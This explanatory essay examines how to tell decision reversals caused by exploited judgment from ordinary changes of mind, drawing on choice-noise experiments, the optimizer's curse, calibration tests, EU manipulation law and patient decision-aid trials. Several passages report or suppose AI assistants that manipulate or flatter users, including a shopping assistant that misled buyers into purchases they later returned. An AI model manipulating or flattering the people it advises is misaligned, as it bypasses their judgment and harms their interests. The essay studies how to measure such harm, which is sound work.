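# Telling decision reversals caused by exploited judgment from ordinary changes of mind

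## What is a decision reversal, and what can cause one?

A decision reversal is the undoing or replacing of an earlier decision, or a person's statement that they would now decide differently. For example, a shopper returns a television, a saver moves her money to another plan, or a patient tells the nurse that he would not have the operation again. Each of them may have acted on advice from a friend, a professional or an AI system, and that advice may have been good, honestly mistaken or dishonest. When many people reverse after taking the same adviser's recommendation, whether we can conclude that the adviser did something wrong depends on how many of them would have reversed anyway.

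Exploitation is the wrong of influencing someone's choice through a limit of their judgment, such as haste or a liking for flattery, instead of giving relevant reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. In its account, rational persuasion offers facts and evidence and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. This category is a little wider than exploitation because it includes plain lying. The paper also separates the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome, which anyone counting reversals needs to do as well. If flattery steers a saver into a plan that happens to suit her, the adviser has still bypassed her judgment, but she has no bad outcome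 to escape and may keep the plan for life.

Unbiased advice, the opposite of exploitative advice, can still be wrong, but its errors do not lean toward anyone's interest and its stated confidence is accurate. If an unbiased adviser tells a hundred clients that she is 70% sure a plan suits them, she will be wrong about roughly thirty, and some of those thirty will find out and reverse their decisions. The baseline reversal rate is the share of people who would reverse within a given period if their advice had been unbiased. An exploitation-driven reversal is one that happened because the adviser exploited the first decision, and that would not have happened after unbiased advice. The second condition is harder to establish because it concerns what would have happened under different advice.

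### Undoing, wishing and regretting

Studies that report "regret" have often measured something else. *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* (Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey of American women. In 2022–2023, 21.3% of those who had undergone tubal sterilisation (having one's tubes tied) said that they definitely or probably wanted it reversed. Chiang and colleagues call this wish "sterilization regret", although the survey questions did not ask about a feeling. The result also depends on wording, as only 13.5% said "definitely yes". Of the women who wanted a reversal, 0.1% had had the surgery. That figure rests on a small sample, but it was still only 0.6% across all survey waves since 2006. A researcher who counted only undone actions would therefore find almost no reversals, while counting stated wishes would put the figure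 at about a fifth of the women.

Regret itself is an emotion. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of research on cancer patients' fertility decisions, describes it as distress or remorse that comes with realising, or imagining, that another choice would have turned out better. Self-blame distinguishes it from disappointment. Some of the researchers the review cites hold that regret changes over time. If so, surveys taken a week and a year after the same decision could give different figures.

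The Decision Regret Scale, a widely used questionnaire, combines the feeling of regret with the wish to choose differently. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* lists its five statements: that it was the right decision, that the patient regrets the choice, that they would make the same choice again, that the choice did a lot of harm, and that the decision was wise. Each answer is converted to a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more regret, and the five scores are averaged. In *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, 136 patients scored about 7 on average for regretting the choice but about 15 for whether they would make it again. At least half of them scored zero on every item, so a minority produced both averages. Still, one plausible reading is that a patient can want to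 choose differently next time without reproaching herself for this choice.

The scale also makes regret look nearly universal when the threshold is low. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* asked 1,373 Canadians about their most difficult treatment decision and found some regret, meaning any score above zero, in 84.3%. Answering "agree" instead of "strongly agree" on a single item adds 25 points to that item and 5 to the average, which is enough to put a person in that group. With the threshold at 25, the share was just under half.

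A reversal can be an undone action or a stated wish to undo one, and a figure for reversals is of little use unless the reader knows which it counts. Regret is different from reversal. A saver may move her money after the birth of a child without regretting the old plan, and a man who regrets selling his house may be unable to buy it back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, counts a regretted action only if the user connects it to the AI's influence.

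### Why researchers count reversals

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of an AI shopping assistant, with a larger language model playing the customer. The first version learned from ratings given as soon as the conversation ended, and the second from ratings that took a simulated outcome of the purchase into account. The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to shop with one version or the other. At the end of the conversation, people rated the two assistants almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their original requirement, such as a certain screen resolution. The first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed at 3.71, and the return rates were 64% and 23%. Liang and colleagues call these regret rates, but they measure how often buyers chose to undo the purchase.

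Reversals are attractive as evidence because the returns clearly showed a difference between the assistants that buyers' satisfaction in the moment did not. But the experiment was an easy case, since every purchase had a right answer and the researchers told every buyer the truth within minutes. Even so, buyers who used the more truthful assistant returned 23% of their purchases, so some reversals are not a sign of a dishonest adviser.

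Many decisions have no known right answer. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a randomised trial in which people spent four days reflecting on their career plans, some in conversation with an AI agent and some in a written journal. Those who talked to the agent ended the programme less committed to their plans. A student who becomes less committed to medicine may have escaped a career that didn't suit her, or an agreeable chatbot may have talked her out of one that did. The trial followed people up after one month, but a career takes decades. When nobody can say which choice was right, or when the outcome is years away, researchers can fall back on the person's own later judgment. This assumes that the later judgment should decide, though the person may be hasty or open to flattery then too.

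### What makes people reverse

Some decision reversals have no cause beyond *choice noise*, which is variation in a person's answers to the same question when neither information nor circumstances have changed. For example, a man who likes two coats about equally buys the grey one on Saturday and exchanges it for the blue one on Monday. Had he first gone shopping on Monday, he might have bought the blue one and later exchanged it for the grey one.

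*Learning* is a change of mind caused by new information about the options or about one's own tastes. For example, a woman buys a year's gym membership and finds after six visits that she hates gyms. Neither she nor an adviser could have known this for certain beforehand.

*Changed circumstances* are events after the decision that make a once suitable choice unsuitable. For example, a tenant signs a two-year lease and then loses the job that paid for it. *Sterilization, Infecundity, and Reproductive Autonomy in Rural, Suburban, and Urban America* cites research linking the wish to reverse a sterilisation to generally unforeseeable events, such as the end of one relationship and the start of another.

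People can also reverse a decision because the effect of persuasion wears off. A couple may leave a holiday-home presentation enthusiastic about what they signed, then be unable to say a few days later why they signed it. This can happen even when the speaker was honest. A stirring, accurate talk on the merits of cycling may lead a few people to buy bicycles that they return the following week.

Advice received after a decision can also cause a reversal. For example, a man trades in his new car because his brother-in-law tells him it will lose its value quickly. The brother-in-law may be right, but he may also have a car to sell. In that case, the man's judgment was exploited when he traded in the car, and his original purchase was sound.

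Finally, a person may reverse a decision because she discovers that her judgment was exploited. For example, an investor reads that the supposedly independent broker who praised her instincts earned a commission on the fund he recommended, and she sells her holding that evening.

Even a buyer's discovery that she was flattered doesn't show that the flattery caused her decision. If she would have bought the same fund without the praise, it had no effect on her choice, and she is reacting only to the attempt. The opposite mistake, treating an exploitation-driven reversal as ordinary learning, is probably more common. Suppose an adviser hurries a saver into a plan with high fees, and she leaves three months later after reading the fee table. She did learn something, as she says, but the reversal is still exploitation-driven if unbiased advice would have shown her the fees at the start and she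 would then have chosen a plan she kept. What triggered a reversal is a separate question from what was wrong with the first decision. Chiang and colleagues make a similar point about sterilisation. A woman's wish for reversal may reflect a life change that altered her family preferences, or it may point to poor counselling, a lack of alternatives or pressure to consent, and her survey answer could be the same in each case.

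### The 240 who switched

In an invented example, a thousand people talk to an AI assistant about savings plans, and each picks one. Within 90 days, 240 of them have switched plans. These switches are undone actions, and nobody has asked the savers about their wishes or feelings. A critic who suspects the assistant of flattering its users might claim that these 240 people, nearly a quarter of the total, switched because they were thinking clearly again.

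All the causes above could have contributed to the 240 switches, in unknown proportions. Suppose 230 of the thousand people would have switched after unbiased advice. The excess is then 10 people, or one percentage point, which is within the 13 or 14 people by which chance alone typically moves a count of this size. If the baseline were 90, the excess would be 150, which would need an explanation other than chance. If it were 300, fewer people switched than would have after unbiased advice, possibly because the assistant flattered them so well that they stopped looking at other plans. These baselines are invented, as is the 240, but they show that the same count is compatible with an assistant that does no harm, one that harms people by causing them to switch, and one that harms people by keeping them from switching. Knowing how accurate and how confident an unbiased adviser would be helps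 predict the true baseline, which can't be inferred from the 240 alone.

The question is therefore what these people would have done had they received different advice. Nobody can observe this for a single saver, because she had only one of the two conversations. For groups, researchers can estimate it by assigning people to conditions at random. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery win between themselves and a malaria charity. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT, with another person, or with no one. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could use the no-advice group's behaviour to estimate what the others would have done without advice. They found that neither kind of advice changed what people did when real money was at stake.

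A comparison group that gets no advice still differs from the ideal, which is a group that gets unbiased advice, and comparison groups can differ from that ideal in other ways. Akbulut and colleagues had participants divide a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, either after chatting with a model that promoted one of the funds or after reading information cards that also favored one. Their comparison therefore measures what the conversation added to slanted information. Estimating what people would have done after unbiased advice would require a different comparison group.

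### The same comparison in EU law

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, includes this counterfactual in its ban on certain manipulative systems. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The system must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, "causing them to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and the result must be significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which quote this provision in full and are not binding, add that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situational factors. Article 5(1)(b) uses "exploit"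 more narrowly, for vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

The phrase is older than the AI Act. The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, defines material distortion as impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so causing him "to take a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise". The European Union's (2026) version, consolidated to 27 September 2026, has the same words. Article 6 repeats them for misleading practices, which may include factually correct statements. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the CJEU, the Union's highest court, held that a practice is not misleading under that article unless it meets this condition.

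The legal test and the baseline reversal rate still concern different decisions. The legal "otherwise" refers to whether the saver would have picked this plan in the first place, while the baseline rate concerns whether she would later have left whatever plan unbiased advice led her to. The standard of proof differs too. According to the European Commission's guidelines, an authority applying the consumer directive need not prove that anyone's behaviour changed. It need only show that the practice was likely to change an average consumer's decision, and this is not a statistical test. An authority could therefore act against the savings assistant even if none of the thousand savers had switched. The 240 switches would also not be enough to prove a breach of either law, since every one of those savers might have picked the same plan after honest advice and left it for her own reasons.

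## How often do people reverse when nothing has changed?

Some of the 240 savers would probably have switched plans even without advice or any change in their circumstances or the plans. To estimate how many people might do this, researchers ask participants to choose between the same two gambles more than once, without revealing any winnings in between. A reversal in these experiments is a different answer to the same question, and participants don't have to undo an earlier choice.

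In Camerer's *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories* (1989), 31.6% of 348 MBA students chose differently when they saw the same pair of gambles a second time. Random choice would have produced a rate of about 50%. Each student received a booklet with one pair of gambles per page and saw one of the pairs twice. In one pair, the first gamble offered a 60% chance of $5, and the second offered a 40% chance of $5 and a 10% chance of $10, so both were worth $3 on average. Students who played a gamble for real money were no more consistent than those who received a flat $2. Camerer also cites a reversal rate of 26.5% from a 1987 paper by Starmer and Sugden.

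Students changed their answers more often when more pairs separated the two askings. The figure was 24.1% with at most three other pairs in between, 33.1% with four to seven, and 36.2% with eight to eleven. Of the 30 students who saw the same pair twice in a row, only four changed. Camerer suggests that memory plays a part, since a student who remembers her first answer can repeat it. Both askings took place in a single sitting of 5 to 25 minutes. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, put 100 questions of this kind to people on two separate occasions, which makes remembering harder. But a longer gap also makes it harder to be sure that nothing else has changed.

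### From noisy answers to a reversal rate

A simple model connects these rates to how unsure people are. Suppose someone picks the option she favours with probability p each time, and her second answer doesn't depend on her first. She can switch in either direction, each with probability p(1−p), so the chance of a reversal is 2p(1−p). With p = 0.85, it is 25.5%. At that rate, if the thousand savers had only two plans to choose from and a researcher asked them to choose again, about 255 would name the other plan. That is more than the 240 who switched, although the 240 actually moved their money.

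If someone picks one of two options with probability p each time, their reversal rate can't exceed 50%, which it reaches when p is 0.5. Camerer's 31.6% corresponds to a p of about 0.80. With more than two options, the chance of a reversal is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Someone who picks among three plans with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would reverse 46% of the time.

In the two-option model, half of all reversals are toward the option a person usually prefers, and half are away from it. A researcher looking for people correcting their mistakes will therefore find many apparent corrections, even if everyone's preferences are fixed and their answers vary only at random. We also can't tell from the overall reversal rate how unsure any one person is. A rate of about 25% could come from a population in which everyone has a p of 0.85, or from one in which half the people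 choose at random and the other half always choose the same option.

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 undergraduates to choose between gambles in ten questions, which they repeated at intervals without warning. They found that 90% of the students gave varying answers. This is far higher than Camerer's rate because it counts anyone who varied at least once, on any of the ten questions, over three askings. On each of the four questions designed to be hard, between 39% and 51% of students varied. When three answers to a two-way question are not all the same, exactly two of the three possible pairs differ, so the average reversal rate between two askings is two-thirds of those figures, or 26% to 34%, which is close to Camerer's. If varying on one hard question had been independent of varying on another, about 91% of students would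 have varied on at least one of the four. The 90% is thus roughly what ordinary choice noise produces when people answer several questions repeatedly.

### Why close calls reverse most

Noise has the most effect when the options are nearly equal in value to the person choosing. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions, a person accumulates evidence for options A and B from moment to moment:

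X(t) = X(t−1) + α(u(A) − u(B)) + ε(t)

Here X is the running total, u(A) and u(B) are the values of the options, α is a positive constant and ε is a random error. She chooses A when the total reaches an upper threshold and B when it reaches a lower one. If A is much better, the total usually climbs straight to the upper threshold. If the options are close in value, the random errors dominate, so the total takes longer to reach a threshold and more often reaches the wrong one.

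In the continuous-time version of this model, doubling the difference in value between two options squares the odds of picking the better one. For a person who picks the better option with probability p = 0.85, doubling the difference raises those odds from about 5.7 to 1 to about 32 to 1 and lowers the reversal rate from 25.5% to about 6%. Halving the original difference raises the reversal rate to about 42%.

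However, a small difference in money doesn't always make a choice close. In one of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions, the first gamble paid 17 tokens for certain and the second paid 17 or 18 with equal chances. A token was worth five cents, so the second was better by only 2.5 cents on average. Yet just 6% of students varied their choice, presumably because the second gamble could never pay less. In one of the hard questions, the first gamble paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances, while the second paid between 32 and 56. The averages were eleven times as far apart, but 45% of students varied.

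The second question is hard because it requires weighing a higher average against a higher risk. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) illustrates the same difficulty with phone plans. A plan at $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte is clearly better than one at $10.95 plus $4.45 for nearly anyone who uses data. A plan at $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte is harder to compare with that second plan, because it is cheaper only for someone who uses more than about 7.4 gigabytes a month. Across choices between goods, gambles and delayed payments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to answer inconsistently when the trade-offs were hardest than when they were easiest. Shubatt and Yang found that the options being close in value did not fully explain this. People choosing between savings plans should therefore reverse more often when they have to trade low fees against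 easy withdrawals than when one plan is clearly best, whoever advises them.

Some close choices are ties. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose more than one item from menus of gift-card pairs, all worth £20. When the menu had two items, people chose both 16% of the time. If they had been made to pick one and had tossed a coin each time, half of those choices would have changed on a repeat, so ties alone would produce a reversal rate of about 8%. That is well below the rates for gambles, although gift cards may be easier to choose between. Being torn seems to be much more common than being indifferent. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, gave people a list of choices between a fixed option and one that varied, and allowed them to randomise. Most people randomised on most questions, over ranges of values that the researchers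 call "very large".

Response times help identify close calls. In Agranov and Ortoleva's earlier experiment, the median time for a first answer was 10 seconds on the hard questions and 4 seconds on the easy ones. But on the same hard question, students who varied their answers generally took no longer than students who didn't. A long pause therefore seems to be a better sign of a difficult question than of a person who will reverse.

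Response times can also help show which of two conflicting answers reflects a person's preference. Suppose a woman picks plan A on 60% of occasions and plan B on the other 40%. B might still be worth more to her on average, if she leans slightly toward A most of the time and strongly toward B the rest of the time. In that case, her choices of B should be quick, because a large difference in value makes for a fast decision. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, turn this into a test. Suppose she picks A with probability p above one-half. She values A at least as highly as B if, for every time limit, the share of her B choices made within it is at most p/(1−p) times the corresponding share for A. With p = 0.6, the multiplier is 1.5. The test assumes that a larger difference in value always means a faster choice, but it requires no assumption about the shape of the noise.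 It also requires many choices, so it can't be used for a saver who picks a plan only once.

### Different answers on purpose

Some changes of answer are not errors. In a later part of the 2015 experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked seven of the questions three times in a row and told the students in advance about the repetition. Even then, 71% of students changed their answer at least once. They could not combine winnings from different answers, because only one randomly chosen round from these two parts counted toward their pay.

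The researchers also asked the students why they had varied their answers. Two assistants classified the explanations and agreed on 52 of them. Of those 52 students, 41 said they had varied deliberately, and six said they had changed their minds. One wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try." The response times also suggest that the students were not deciding afresh each time. On hard questions, the first answer took a median of 7 seconds, while the second and third took 2 seconds each, about as long as it takes to move the mouse.

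One explanation is hedging. Suppose a student isn't sure how much risk she can tolerate. If she is bold, she values the first gamble at $10 and the second at $6, and if she is cautious, she values them the other way round. If she judges each option by the lower of its two possible values, both gambles are worth $6, but a coin toss between them is worth about $8 whether she is bold or cautious. In the earlier part of the experiment, 29% of students had paid five cents at least once to have a computer toss the coin for them.

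Researchers disagree about whether deliberate mixing is the main cause. Adeney's experiment in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed to separate the possible reasons for choosing a mixture of two options, found that noisy choice explained most cases, while a real taste for mixtures explained few. Agranov and Ortoleva also acknowledge that their conclusion assumes a person's tastes stay fixed between consecutive questions.

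The dispute matters for the baseline because a student who answers A, B, A to spread her bets has not changed her mind. To the extent that people do this, experiments with gambles overstate how many would reverse a single decision. A saver who picks one plan can't spread her bets across several answers.

### When people are invited to revise

Camerer also gave 80 of the students an explicit chance to change their minds. Each student drew a ticket that determined which pair of gambles would count for money, and could then switch to the other gamble in that pair. Only two switched. If the students had chosen again as inconsistently as they did on the repeated question, about 25 would have switched.

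Camerer concludes that conscious reversals (2.5%) are much rarer than unconscious ones (31.6%). The written instructions may have contributed, since they warned students that they would lose the payoff if they changed or erased anything, and some may still have been wary when offered the chance to switch. But the gap is large, and most of it plausibly arises because a person who answers a question again has to decide again, while a person who sees her earlier answer can leave it alone. If she was torn the first time, she has little reason to bother switching.

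In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed people which of their choices conflicted with standard principles of rational choice and let them reconsider. The idea is that first answers may contain mistakes, so the reconsidered ones are a better guide to what people want. Camerer, summarising earlier research, notes that people often revise their choices when someone points out a violation, but that many well-informed people reject the principles instead.

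If people become more consistent after seeing that their answers conflict, that doesn't prove they corrected mistakes. Consider people who gave two different answers to the same question, and who each time give one answer with probability 0.85 and the other with probability 0.15. If they answer twice more at random with the same probabilities, their new answers will agree 74.5% of the time. The share who are inconsistent will have fallen from all of them to about a quarter, though nobody has learned or corrected anything. Stronger evidence of correction would be, for example, that people agreed with themselves more often than a group who answered again without seeing the conflict. Even then, some might have made their answers consistent only because a researcher had drawn attention to them.

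### Why laboratory rates don't carry over

We can't simply subtract the experiments' 25% or 30% from the savers' reversal rate, because the experiments count changed answers, which take no effort, while the 240 savers had to act. The more effort an action takes, the wider the gap can be between what people say and what they do, as the sterilisation survey showed. Switching a savings plan is far easier than having an operation, so the rate of switching presumably falls less far below the rate of changed answers.

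It is less clear whether people choose more steadily when more money is at stake. Agranov and Ortoleva found no sign of this when they put one of their hard questions to 26 other students for ten times the money. Half of them varied their choices, compared with 45% in the main experiment. Still, the most these students could win was $45, and people may behave differently with their retirement savings.

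People who are consistent in a laboratory are not necessarily consistent elsewhere. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,055 Chinese supermarket customers' choices in an investment task with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. It measured how closely each person's choices fitted a single stable set of preferences as prices changed, not whether they answered a repeated question the same way. The scores from the investment task and the supermarket were uncorrelated. Choices in the supermarket also tended to be more random, even though the customers were spending their own money on familiar food. Some of that apparent randomness came from seasons, discounts and the time of day.

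Camerer's students had one chance to switch, but a saver can switch every time she looks at her account. Suppose savers log in once a week and 2.5% of them switch at each login. If each decision were independent, about 26% would switch at least once in 12 weeks, slightly more than the 240 in a thousand. The true figure should be lower, because someone who has left her plan alone eleven times is probably not much tempted to switch on the twelfth. But it could still be many times the 2.5% from a single offer, and it would depend on both how often savers look at their plans and how unsure they are.

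## What reversal rate would unbiased advice produce?

Even a perfectly honest adviser would see some clients reverse their decisions. In the savings example, we can estimate how many by adding up the switches that ordinary causes would produce over 90 days. The inputs are invented, but a researcher could in principle measure each one.

Suppose 15% of an unbiased adviser's recommendations don't suit the person who receives them, because the adviser misjudged either the plan or the saver. That is 150 of the thousand savers. Half of them find out within 90 days, for example when they try to withdraw money and meet a delay, and 80% of those who find out switch plans. This gives 60 people, or 6%. Another 5% switch because of changed circumstances, and 7% switch from choice noise. The last figure lies between the 2.5% of Camerer's students who switched when offered one chance and the 26% that weekly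 chances could produce over 12 weeks. The baseline is then:

(0.15 × 0.5 × 0.8) + 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.18

So unbiased advice would have led to about 180 switches, about 60 fewer than the actual 240. An adviser who always recommended what suited the client would still see 12% of clients switch, because she can't prevent job losses or make an ambivalent client certain.

Adding the causes slightly overstates the total, since a saver can lose her job and also discover that the plan never suited her. If the three causes are independent, the share of people with at least one is 1 − (0.94 × 0.95 × 0.93), or about 17%. But the sum leaves out fading enthusiasm and new advice from other people.

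### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The range for choice noise comes from the two figures above. The other ranges are guesses at plausible values.

| Input | Value in the example | Range tried | Resulting baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that don't suit the person | 15% | 5% to 30% | 14% to 24% |
| Share of those people who find out within 90 days | 50% | 10% to 90% | 13.2% to 22.8% |
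| Share of those who find out and then switch | 80% | 20% to 100% | 13.5% to 19.5% |
| Switches from changed circumstances | 5% | 1% to 10% | 14% to 23% |
| Switches from choice noise | 7% | 2.5% to 26% | 13.5% to 37% |

Choice noise affects the baseline most, mainly because we know so little about it. Its lead is much smaller if we simply double each input. Doubling choice noise adds 7 points to the baseline, compared with 6 for the share of unsuitable recommendations and 5 for changed circumstances.

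However, the first three inputs multiply, so errors in them compound. With all three at the bottom of their ranges, almost nobody switches because of an unsuitable plan, and the baseline is about 12%. With all three at the top, it is 39%. To narrow this range, a researcher should find out how often people switch between plans they like about equally, and how often people with an unsuitable plan notice that it is unsuitable.

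### Why honest estimates lead to disappointment

The calculation treats each plan as either suitable or unsuitable, but advisers often estimate how much each option is worth and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the recommended option will tend to be worse than the adviser predicted. Harrison and March described this effect in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984), and Smith and Winkler named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

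Suppose that each estimate equals the option's true value plus an error that averages zero, and that the adviser recommends the option with the highest estimate. The estimate for the truly best option is right on average, and the recommended option's estimate is at least as high. But the recommended option can't be worth more than the best one, so its estimate must be too high on average, unless the errors never change which option has the highest estimate.

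The size of the effect is easy to work out for three equally good options whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between any two of these errors has an average size of 2/√π, or about 1.13. For any three numbers, the distance from the lowest to the highest is half the sum of the three pairwise differences. Here that distance averages 3/√π, or about 1.69. Because the errors are symmetric around zero, the highest one lies half that distance above zero on average:

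3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85

Suppose that three savings plans would each earn a saver £500, and that an adviser's estimates have a standard deviation of £100. If the adviser recommends the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about £585, so the saver will get about £85 less than she expected, on average. The adviser hasn't flattered or misled her, and she has lost nothing by taking the advice, because the other plans would have earned the same.

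The effect is smaller when one option is clearly best. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, and the adviser picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07, and she picks the best option 98% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation. The effect also grows with the number of options. With 30 equally good options, the average disappointment is about two standard deviations, which could matter for an AI assistant that compares every plan on the market.

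Disappointment can cause reversals if people keep trusting the estimates for the options they turned down. In the example with three £500 plans, the saver eventually learns that her plan earns £500. She still has the adviser's estimate for the runner-up, which is above £500 half the time. When it is, and she takes it at face value, she has a reason to switch, though she would gain nothing by it. She may also trust the adviser less. Smith and Winkler suggest that such disappointment may make decision-makers sceptical of the analyses they commission.

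An adviser can avoid the problem by moving her estimates toward what such options are usually worth. If true values are normally distributed around an average m with variance τ², and the estimation errors have variance σ², the adjusted estimate is:

m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

For example, if plans earn £500 on average and both standard deviations are £100, an estimate of £700 becomes £600. If the adviser has m, τ and σ right, adjusted estimates are right on average, even for the option with the highest adjusted estimate. Smith and Winkler call such methods "disciplined skepticism". Companies face the same problem when they test many changes to a product and keep the ones that seem to work best. Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a correction of this type at Meta and report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that it reduced bias more than existing methods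 did.

An adviser with unbiased estimates can therefore still give biased advice, as defined here, because she overstates her confidence in whatever she recommends. Some of her clients will switch as a result, and those switches would count as excess reversals compared with properly adjusted advice, even though she never exploited anyone's judgment.

### Checking an adviser's stated confidence

A *calibration test* checks whether an adviser's stated confidence is accurate. If she tells a thousand people that a plan is 80% likely to suit them, and everyone later learns whether it did, about 200 should find that it didn't. The number would usually fall between 175 and 225 because of chance. If 300 people found their plan unsuitable, she was overconfident.

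The test works only if everyone with an unsuitable plan finds out. Suppose an adviser claims 90% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, and half of the clients with unsuitable plans never notice. Then 10% of her clients discover a problem, and she looks well calibrated. The test also requires a fixed definition of what suits a person. If suitability depends on how things turn out, a job loss that nobody could have foreseen would count against her unless her stated confidence had allowed for such events.

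The 20% also differs from the reversal rate. If half of the 200 people with unsuitable plans find out and 80% of those act, only 80 people, or 8% of all clients, switch for this reason. Others will switch because of changed circumstances or choice noise, even though their plans suited them when they chose. To calculate the assistant's accuracy from 240 switches, we would need to know all of these rates. In the example, 240 switches are 24% of clients, and subtracting the 12% for circumstances and noise leaves 12%. Dividing that by 0.4, the share of people with unsuitable plans who find out and act, implies that 30% of recommendations were unsuitable. If everyone with an unsuitable plan had found out, the same 240 switches would imply only 15%.

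An adviser can pass the test and still be biased. Suppose she tells every client that their plan is 80% likely to suit them, but half of them get plans that pay her a commission. Those plans suit 70% of the people who choose them, while the others suit 90%. Her estimate is right on average, but she overrates the plans that pay her a commission and underrates the rest. Testing the two groups of plans separately would reveal this bias, but it wouldn't detect an adviser who truthfully said a commission-paying plan was 80% likely to suit a client and didn't mention another that was 90% likely to.

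### When good advice raises reversals

Some honest advice makes people more likely to reverse. Imagine an adviser who recommends a plan and adds: "Look at the fee on your first statement. If it's more than £10, you'd be better off in the other plan." If this raises the share of people who notice an unsuitable plan from 50% to 90%, the baseline rises from 18% to 22.8%. If everyone notices, it rises to 24%, the same rate at which the savers switched. In both cases, the extra people who switch are better off for it.

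Another adviser might recommend unsuitable plans to 25% of his clients but make the fees so hard to find that only a fifth of those clients notice. With the other inputs unchanged, 4% of his clients switch because of an unsuitable plan, and the total reversal rate is 16%. He has done more harm than the honest adviser, yet fewer of his clients reverse their decisions.

Information can also prevent reversals if people receive it before they choose, because fewer of them pick something unsuitable. The two effects can cancel out. If a warning raises the share of people who notice an unsuitable choice from 50% to 90%, but lowers the share who make one from 15% to about 8.3%, the baseline stays at 18%. We can't determine from the model which effect is larger in practice, but we can measure it in trials of balanced information.

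### Patient decision aids

Medicine has the largest body of such trials. A *patient decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a medical decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out what matters most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials compared these aids with usual care, which could mean general information, a guideline summary or nothing.

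The aids improved the decisions themselves. *Utiliser des outils d'aide à la décision pour les patients* (Henrard, 2024), an appraisal of the review, reports that patients' knowledge scores averaged 58.6 out of 100 with usual care and 70.3 with an aid. The aids also raised the share of patients with an accurate idea of the risks from 28.1% to 53.2%, and the share whose choice matched their values from 29.5% to 48.1%.

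Even with an aid, about half of the patients did not make a choice that counted as matching their values. The trials generally counted a choice as matching only if the patient also knew enough about the options, so a patient could choose a treatment that suited her and still not be counted because she knew too little. The result still shows that many people remain poorly informed after getting balanced information, which is one reason to expect later changes of mind.

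The aids had little effect on regret, which Stacey and colleagues treated as a possible harm. In 22 studies with 3,707 participants, regret averaged 1.23 points lower with an aid on a 0 to 100 scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.05 points lower to 0.59 points higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Even a drop of 3.05 points is smaller than the effect of moving one answer by one step. According to Henrard, the average score was 15.6 with usual care, so nearly all of the regret remained after patients had received balanced information. *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids* reports a similar result from three studies of online aids for women considering breast reconstruction. Regret was 1.55 points lower with an aid, with an interval from 6 points lower to 2.9 points higher.

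One explanation is that patients' regret depends largely on how the treatment turns out, which an aid can't control. Another is that an aid prevents some poor choices but also makes patients more aware of what they gave up. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right. Nor can we learn much from them about exploitation, because patients in usual care are mostly less informed rather than manipulated. An aid might reduce regret much more when compared with an adviser who flattered patients into surgery.

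The evidence on reversals is thinner. Henrard reports that 25 studies in the 2024 review looked at whether patients kept to the option they had chosen. Five found that aids helped, and 20 found no significant effect. Cochrane's summary of the review, *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*, calls the evidence on this question inadequate. None of the studies measured whether patients got the health outcomes they had wanted, so they can't support a full calibration test.

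The most relevant trial described in the review's 2017 edition is PANDAs, which tested a booklet for people with type 2 diabetes who were considering insulin. *Investigating active ingredients in a complex intervention*, a study nested within the trial, reports that the trial included 175 patients in 49 English general practices. The booklet described three choices: changing nothing, following existing diabetes advice more regularly, or adding insulin. Six months later, 68.1% of patients in the booklet group said they had kept to their initial choice, compared with 56.3% in the usual-care group. So about 32% had reversed after balanced information and about 44% without it.

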